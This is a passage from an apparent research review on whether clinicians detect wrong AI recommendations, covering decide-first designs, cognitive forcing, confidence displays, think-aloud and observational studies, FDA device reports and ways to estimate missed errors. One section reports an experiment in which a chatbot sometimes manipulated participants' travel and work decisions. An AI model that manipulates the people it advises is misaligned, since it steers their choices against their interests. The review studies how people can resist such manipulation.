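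The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help a physician choose which recommendations to check, and it would not reveal a new fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives the example of a heart-screening system that works reliably for months and then suddenly starts missing murmurs. The system's past accuracy would still look excellent after the fault began.

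The cues take a physician little time, though the hospital has to run three more models for each recommendation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two, as the intensive care physicians did, but they may also defend their own answer when the AI is right.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, a task from their own work. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

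The table covers the findings on which radiologists should disagree least, where the researchers' labels are most reliable.

| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: radiologist also right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong: radiologist right | 62% | 66% |

Each finding is either present or absent, so these figures also give the rejection rates. Radiologists who decided first rejected more of the AI's wrong outputs than those who saw the AI from the start (66% against 62%), and more of its right ones (6% against 4%). Their d′ was 2.0 and their c was 0.6, compared with 2.1 and 0.7 for the other group. Deciding first seems to have made them a little more willing to reject the AI's outputs without making them better at recognising its errors. With so few participants, the differences in the table could easily be due to chance, although across all findings the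 group that decided first agreed with the AI significantly less often (89% against 91%).

Taken at face value, these figures mean that deciding first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. This calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, but a hospital might still accept lower overall accuracy if the AI's errors were especially dangerous.

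#### Reluctance to revise

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they probably kept many mistakes that it could have corrected. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people who reverse a decision regret it more afterwards, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

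Clinicians are sometimes more willing to change their minds. In the earlier experiment with X-rays and heatmaps, participants also made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but became considerably more accurate when the AI was right. The veterinary radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings to make changes, which may have discouraged them.

Another drawback was that when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had decided first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Disagreement is one of the few warnings a clinician gets that somebody is wrong, so it matters if a measure meant to improve safety makes clinicians less likely to seek a second opinion. The radiologists who decided first also found the AI less useful.

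However, they did not take longer on average, with both groups spending about 190 seconds per image. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a modest delay.

Patients may prefer physicians to make their own assessment before using AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports vignette experiments in which people were averse to physicians using AI for diagnosis, but not when the physician had first reached an independent assessment.

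### Making people think before they accept

Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step to the interface that makes users think before accepting advice. Other kinds make users wait for the answer or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions in an experiment with 199 people, comparing these three designs with two ordinary explanation formats and with no AI.

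The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues, who proposed the cost-benefit account of checking, point out that the designs also reduced reliance on correct predictions. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

This trade-off matters in a hospital because clinicians have to use the same interface hundreds of times. Someone who resents a compulsory step may type anything to get past it, and then the step takes time without prompting any thought. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

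Thinking harder also may not help if the clinician has no new information to consider. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs still explain only the option the machine chose. A physician who has to wait 30 seconds before accepting a noradrenaline dose of 0.70 learns nothing in that time about why 0.05 might be better. The evidence card in Han's experiment at least gave readers evidence to examine.

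#### A test in mental health emergencies

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs did not reduce the effect of the bias.

The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, a trait that describes a person's willingness to do mental work they could avoid. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also cites evidence that people high in this trait benefit more from forcing. If clinicians respond the same way, forcing would be least useful for those least inclined to check.

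Changing the wording of the advice worked better in a similar task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts on whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged something about the case, without recommending an action.

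This is a good result, but the task favoured any format that weakened the AI's influence, because participants had no bias that the AI could correct. A flag might also weaken correct advice that a clinician needs, and the comparison with unaided decisions cannot show whether it does.

#### Warnings without recognition

A warning can change what people do without helping them see what is wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings did not significantly increase flagging.

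Some participants also had to write a response to the warning. The researchers had expected that this might help, but these participants followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning or with the warning alone. The main results concern manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether the warnings also put people off good ones.

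The task was far from medicine, but the result is relevant to the traffic light. Physicians may also have followed fewer wrong recommendations without being able to identify the errors in them. Correct warnings would still protect patients, but physicians would be no better at catching errors that the light doesn't flag.

Withholding part of an explanation is a milder form of cognitive forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations probably made the answers in these tasks easy to verify, as the drawn routes did in the maze experiments, so hiding part of them removed useful information.

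### Displaying uncertainty

A system could also show how uncertain its advice is. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, including one where a chatbot began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The traffic light is similar, but it came with the accuracy figure and took its ratings from several models. None of the clinician trials described so far compared a group given a confidence score with a group given the same advice without one, so the effect of the score alone is unknown for both wrong and right recommendations.

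The veterinary experiment shows how a confidence score can mislead. All the radiologists eventually saw the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle marking scores of 60% or above. By the researchers' labels, only 52% of the findings with a triangle were really there. The researchers had warned the radiologists not to read the scores as true probabilities, but a busy clinician might well do so.

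The triangle also seems to have mattered much more than the number beside it:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Radiologists who saw the AI from the start | Radiologists who decided first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59%, no triangle | Reported it in 20% of cases | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, triangle | Reported it in 48% of cases | 40% |

The share of radiologists who reported a finding more than doubled just above the threshold, which a few extra points of confidence should not cause. Findings just above the threshold may have been somewhat easier to see, but the triangle probably caused most of the increase. Physicians could react to a traffic light in the same way, treating average confidences of 89% and 91% as quite different because one is red and the other orange.

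A score also doesn't tell the clinician what to check. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues tested explanations of the AI's uncertainty that pointed out where its sources agreed or conflicted. A clinical version might read, "The lactate suggests shock, but the blood pressure has been stable for six hours," and a physician could verify both facts. Participants rated the underlying documents as the most useful information however certain the AI was, which is some reason to think that an uncertainty display should direct clinicians to the evidence rather than replace it.

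### Training in known failure modes

Training could teach clinicians which errors to expect. The traffic light trial cannot show whether this works, because every participant had at least 10 hours of AI training. Controlled tests of such training with clinicians seem scarce. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture on AI's limits and a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, and describes research on automation bias at that stage of medical school as limited.

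Research on misinformation offers a rough guide because it also tests whether people can be taught to recognise a type of error in advance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which such training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In signal detection terms, it raised d′ instead of just moving the threshold. But they also cite five experiments in which people who learned to spot emotional manipulation got better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the chatbot experiment, a briefing beforehand did not significantly reduce how often people followed manipulative recommendations.

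Training about a specific fault should work better than a general warning, since clinicians then know what to look for. A clinician who knew that the biased model in Jabbour's experiment overrated pneumonia in older patients could check those patients' X-rays more carefully, or could disregard the model for all of them and lose its correct diagnoses too. A trial could test which happens by training half of its clinicians and then showing all of them X-rays of older patients with and without pneumonia. It should also include errors that the training did not mention, because clinicians who have learned to look for one fault may pay less attention to others.

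## Interviews and records from hospital use

In the trials of warnings and other prompts, researchers could count missed errors because they knew in advance which recommendations were wrong. Hospitals rarely know this, so evidence from practice comes from what clinicians say about AI, what observers see them do, and the records they create when they override a system or report a problem with it.

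### Thinking aloud about sepsis advice

Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) ran a think-aloud study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, in which 24 intensive care clinicians in the eastern United States said whatever crossed their minds as they worked. Over a video call, each clinician read the records of four real patients with sepsis and decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain each patient's fluids and vasopressors.

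The clinicians chose a treatment for the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The first recommendation was only text, the second came with the five patient features that most influenced it, and the third came with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. The study shows how clinicians decided what to do with advice they might not like. It cannot show how often they caught errors, because nobody knows whether the AI or the usual practice was right.

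| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Kept to their own plan in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiated | 12 | Often accepted part of the advice, such as the drug but not the dose; uninfluenced in 18 of 36 decisions |
| Considered | 3 | Followed the advice fully in 3 of 9 decisions, mainly when unsure, and otherwise ignored it |
| Trusted | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice in all 6 decisions |

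These patterns did not seem to depend on seniority. Both clinicians who trusted the AI were attending physicians, the most senior group.

Clinicians mostly compared the advice with their own plan, their usual doses and the sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. One stopped trusting the AI because it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. Another said that giving 75 ml of fluid over four hours was like "sprinkling water on her". Clinicians can make these comparisons without an explanation from the AI, but the comparisons would also lead them to reject an unusual recommendation that was right. The researchers mention some evidence for giving vasopressors earlier than the guidelines suggest.

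Eleven clinicians described examining the patient as a way to check the AI's recommendation, but the study did not allow this. One would have settled a disagreement about fluid by raising the patient's legs and using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. Examining the patient is a stronger check than rereading the record because it produces evidence that the AI did not have.

#### Higher ratings but similar decisions

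Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it listed the important features than when it gave only text, and said the list increased their confidence more. Yet they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time in every format. They chose the same treatment 33% of the time without seeing any recommendation, so most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway. In the bedside simulation, ratings also did not match where physicians looked.

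Explanations did influence some individual decisions. One clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) would favour fluids over vasopressors, so they went against the AI. As in Nagendran's 2023 dosing experiment, however, the listed features explained only how the patient was grouped, not the treatment. The clinician may therefore have rejected the advice by mistaking the low value for the AI's reason for the treatment, even though the decision looks like the way explanations are supposed to protect patients.

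Another clinician dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after the treatment chart showed that few clinicians had restarted them for similar patients. The clinician also mentioned the patient's low and falling blood pressure, so it is hard to say whether the chart led the clinician to reassess the patient or simply to follow the majority.

### Explanations that confused oncologists

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, showed ten oncologists in Madrid a prototype that predicted whether lung cancer would return. The oncologists first saw a risk score of 61% for one patient. The researchers then explained the prediction by showing details of a few past patients who had influenced it.

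Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them. Some thought the system had calculated the score from only the two or three patients on the screen, when it had learned from more than 1,000.

One oncologist did use an explanation to dispute a prediction. The explanation showed a past patient whose surgery and treatment differed from the current patient's, so the oncologist argued that their risks should be very different. A poorly matched example does not show that a score based on more than 1,000 patients is wrong, although the prediction may well have been wrong, since the model was right for only 68% of patients in a separate test.

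Clinicians may also ignore such examples. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe a "digital twin", a computer model that makes predictions about a patient, with a gallery of similar past patients as its explanation. The people who helped build the system liked the gallery, but the wider group of users didn't use it or see its value. In 2025 the developers noticed clinicians trusting predictions unconditionally, including some that the developers knew were wrong. This observation is informal and comes without counts, but it is unusual because someone knew which predictions were wrong while clinicians were trusting the system.

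### What intensive care staff ask for

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses, but no consultants, from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The staff wanted the AI to list factors that supported a decision instead of telling them what to do. They also wanted a short summary with more detail on request, in software they already used.

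One doctor worried that seeing three options would make it harder to think of a fourth. Spitzer's team suspected that ranked lists had this effect on radiologists.

Another doctor did not expect wrong suggestions to cause much trouble, because the team would "respectfully ignore" them. But the doctor also said that everyone misses things in the data, and that a colleague sometimes has to point out an abnormal blood test after a decision. A team can only ignore advice it recognises as wrong, and physicians in the bedside simulation did not stop every unsafe dose.

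#### Why talk is weak evidence of behaviour

Thinking aloud captures only thoughts that people are aware of and can put into words. Anjara and colleagues point out that a demanding screen leaves people with less capacity to speak, and most of their Spanish-speaking participants were thinking aloud in English. Silence is also hard to interpret. Clinicians who ignored the sepsis advice never mentioned it in 3 of their 21 decisions. They may have read and dismissed it, or not read it at all.

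People may also give a reason they thought of only after deciding, especially when a researcher is listening. A clinician who rejects a dose on instinct might explain the choice by citing the guidelines.

Asking clinicians what they want before they have seen a system is even less reliable. The developers of the lung cancer tool had spent months discussing its features with two oncologists, who never made a specific request about how to show the model's accuracy. Yet oncologists in the think-aloud study noticed that this information was missing within minutes of seeing the screen. Interviews and think-aloud studies are therefore most useful for finding misunderstandings, but they cannot show how often clinicians catch errors.

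### Radiologists who questioned the AI

Watching clinicians at work avoids some of these problems. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans, look for breast cancer and estimate children's bone age from X-rays. None of the three tools explained its results.

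Radiologists in all three departments made their own judgement before viewing the AI's result. The two often disagreed, which left radiologists confused and frustrated. But only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account. When the AI circled a spot that they had not identified as a nodule, they typically investigated it as follows:

1. They zoomed in on the spot.
2. They scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan to examine the surrounding tissue. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly.
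3. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. They looked at earlier scans to see whether it had changed.
5. They accepted the AI's result, overruled it or combined it with their own view.

One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks, then accepted two and rejected the third. Another saw that two marks were on normal parts of the bone and rejected both.

These radiologists could check the AI without being given reasons, because the circle marked a precise place to look and the scan contained plenty of evidence about that place.

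#### What stopped the other departments

Radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments mostly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought. Neither attitudes to AI nor seniority explains why the third department differed. Attitudes were similar in all three departments, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

Lebovitz and colleagues noted that radiologists could analyze some types of image in more depth than others. A CT scan offers many slices and settings, while someone who doubts a bone-age estimate has only a flat X-ray to re-examine. Questioning the AI also took time, and although radiologists were already overstretched, the lung radiologists were willing to spend that time because they valued the results. This fits the theory that people check when the benefit seems worth the effort. But the departments also used different tools for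 different diagnoses, so we can't be sure which difference mattered.

The lung radiologists' checks also had a gap. When neither they nor the AI had found a nodule, they felt reassured and quickly finished the report. That is reasonable if the radiologist and the AI tend to miss different nodules. But both could miss a nodule that is hard to see behind the ribs, and nothing on the screen would prompt a second look. Taib's mammography experiment suggests this is a real risk.

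### Records of overrides

Hospital software can record each time a clinician overrides an alert. Reviewers can then read the patient's notes and judge whether the override was appropriate. The share of overrides that were appropriate depends heavily on how often the alerts are wrong, so it does not by itself measure how well clinicians detect errors.

In the test of the Epic Sepsis Model that Sánchez recounts, about 88% of alerts were false, so a clinician who dismissed every alert without reading it would usually have been right.

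Override records also leave out errors of omission, because a clinician cannot override an alert that never appears. Similarly, if an AI drafts a clinical note, the record of edits shows the clinician's changes but not the errors they left in.

### Safety reports on AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Between January 2015 and October 2021, it received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that used machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of them.

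Only 11 reports (4%) described a user who stepped in to prevent harm, for example by noticing that a device had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation. Another 43 (16%) described actual harm. Across these two groups, users caught the problem in 11 of 54 cases (20%).

Neither percentage shows how often clinicians notice wrong recommendations. Most of the reports had nothing to do with recommendations, and 184 were about a single mammography device, usually because of mechanical faults. Only 25 were mainly about an algorithm producing a wrong or inaccurate result. The reports probably also leave out many errors that clinicians caught, because a doctor who notices that a recommended dose is wrong and orders a different one has little reason to tell the FDA.

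Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the reports, but 56% of these involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about faults in the devices. Mistakes by users may be more dangerous, or people may notice them mainly when a patient gets hurt but notice a broken device straight away.

In one reported case, a user working from home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area for a patient's radiotherapy. The people who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The software had not recommended the wrong target, but reviewers could miss an error in an AI's plan in the same way.

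#### Why the number of reports is a poor guide

According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events, but these concerned only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those examined. The other devices may be safe, hospitals may rarely use them, or their errors may go unnoticed.

A large number of reports is also hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports. The FDA's database labels 231 of them as malfunctions, but many resulted from user mistakes, including one case of expired test strips. The paper examines reports on about 950 AI devices and concludes that the current system is not good enough for assessing their safety.

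### Errors that nobody noticed

To calculate how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations, a hospital needs to know how many there were in total. Its records cannot provide this number, because an error that nobody notices leaves no override and often no report. Clinicians can therefore catch most of the reported errors and still miss many others.

Suppose two hospitals each receive 200 wrong recommendations in a year. Staff at Hospital A notice few of the errors but often report the ones they notice. Staff at Hospital B notice most of the errors and usually correct them without reporting them, but the hospital investigates poor outcomes thoroughly, which uncovers more of the errors its staff missed.

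| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 200 |
| Noticed by staff | 60 | 150 |
| Noticed and reported | 20 | 15 |
| Missed at first but reported later | 5 | 15 |
| Catch rate among reported errors | 80% | 50% |
| True catch rate | 30% | 75% |

The reports make Hospital A look safer, although its staff miss 140 errors and Hospital B's staff miss only 50. If Hospital B stopped investigating poor outcomes, the share of its reported errors that staff had caught would rise towards 100%, even though the staff would be no more vigilant.

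#### Estimating the missing number

A hospital could estimate how many errors its clinicians miss by reviewing a random sample of the recommendations they accepted. Suppose clinicians receive 10,000 recommendations, accept 9,500 and reject 500. Independent reviewers judge a sample from each group:

| | Total | Reviewed | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 500 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 |
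| Accepted | 9,500 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 190 |

catch rate = 100 / (100 + 190) ≈ 34%

This estimate is rough, because finding 10 errors in 500 recommendations is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone means the catch rate could be between 22% and 52%. The reviewers would also have to judge each case without knowing what the AI had recommended, or they might accept the same wrong advice as the clinicians. This method would not count omissions unless the reviewers also sampled patients for whom the AI had recommended nothing.

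### Whether explanations help in practice

None of these hospital studies or records compares how often clinicians catch errors with and without an explanation. The radiologists' tools gave no explanations. The intensive care clinicians and oncologists saw explanations, but the researchers did not know which recommendations were wrong. Research on how people use AI in hospitals is also limited more generally. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), most studies in the field test algorithms alone rather than how radiologists work with them.

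A hospital could make this comparison by randomly turning explanations on for some weeks and off for others, then having reviewers check a sample of the accepted recommendations. If 2% of accepted recommendations were wrong without explanations and 1% were wrong with them, reviewers would need to judge about 2,300 from each set of weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably need more in practice, because decisions by the same clinician are not independent. They would also have to sample rejected recommendations, in case explanations made clinicians reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.
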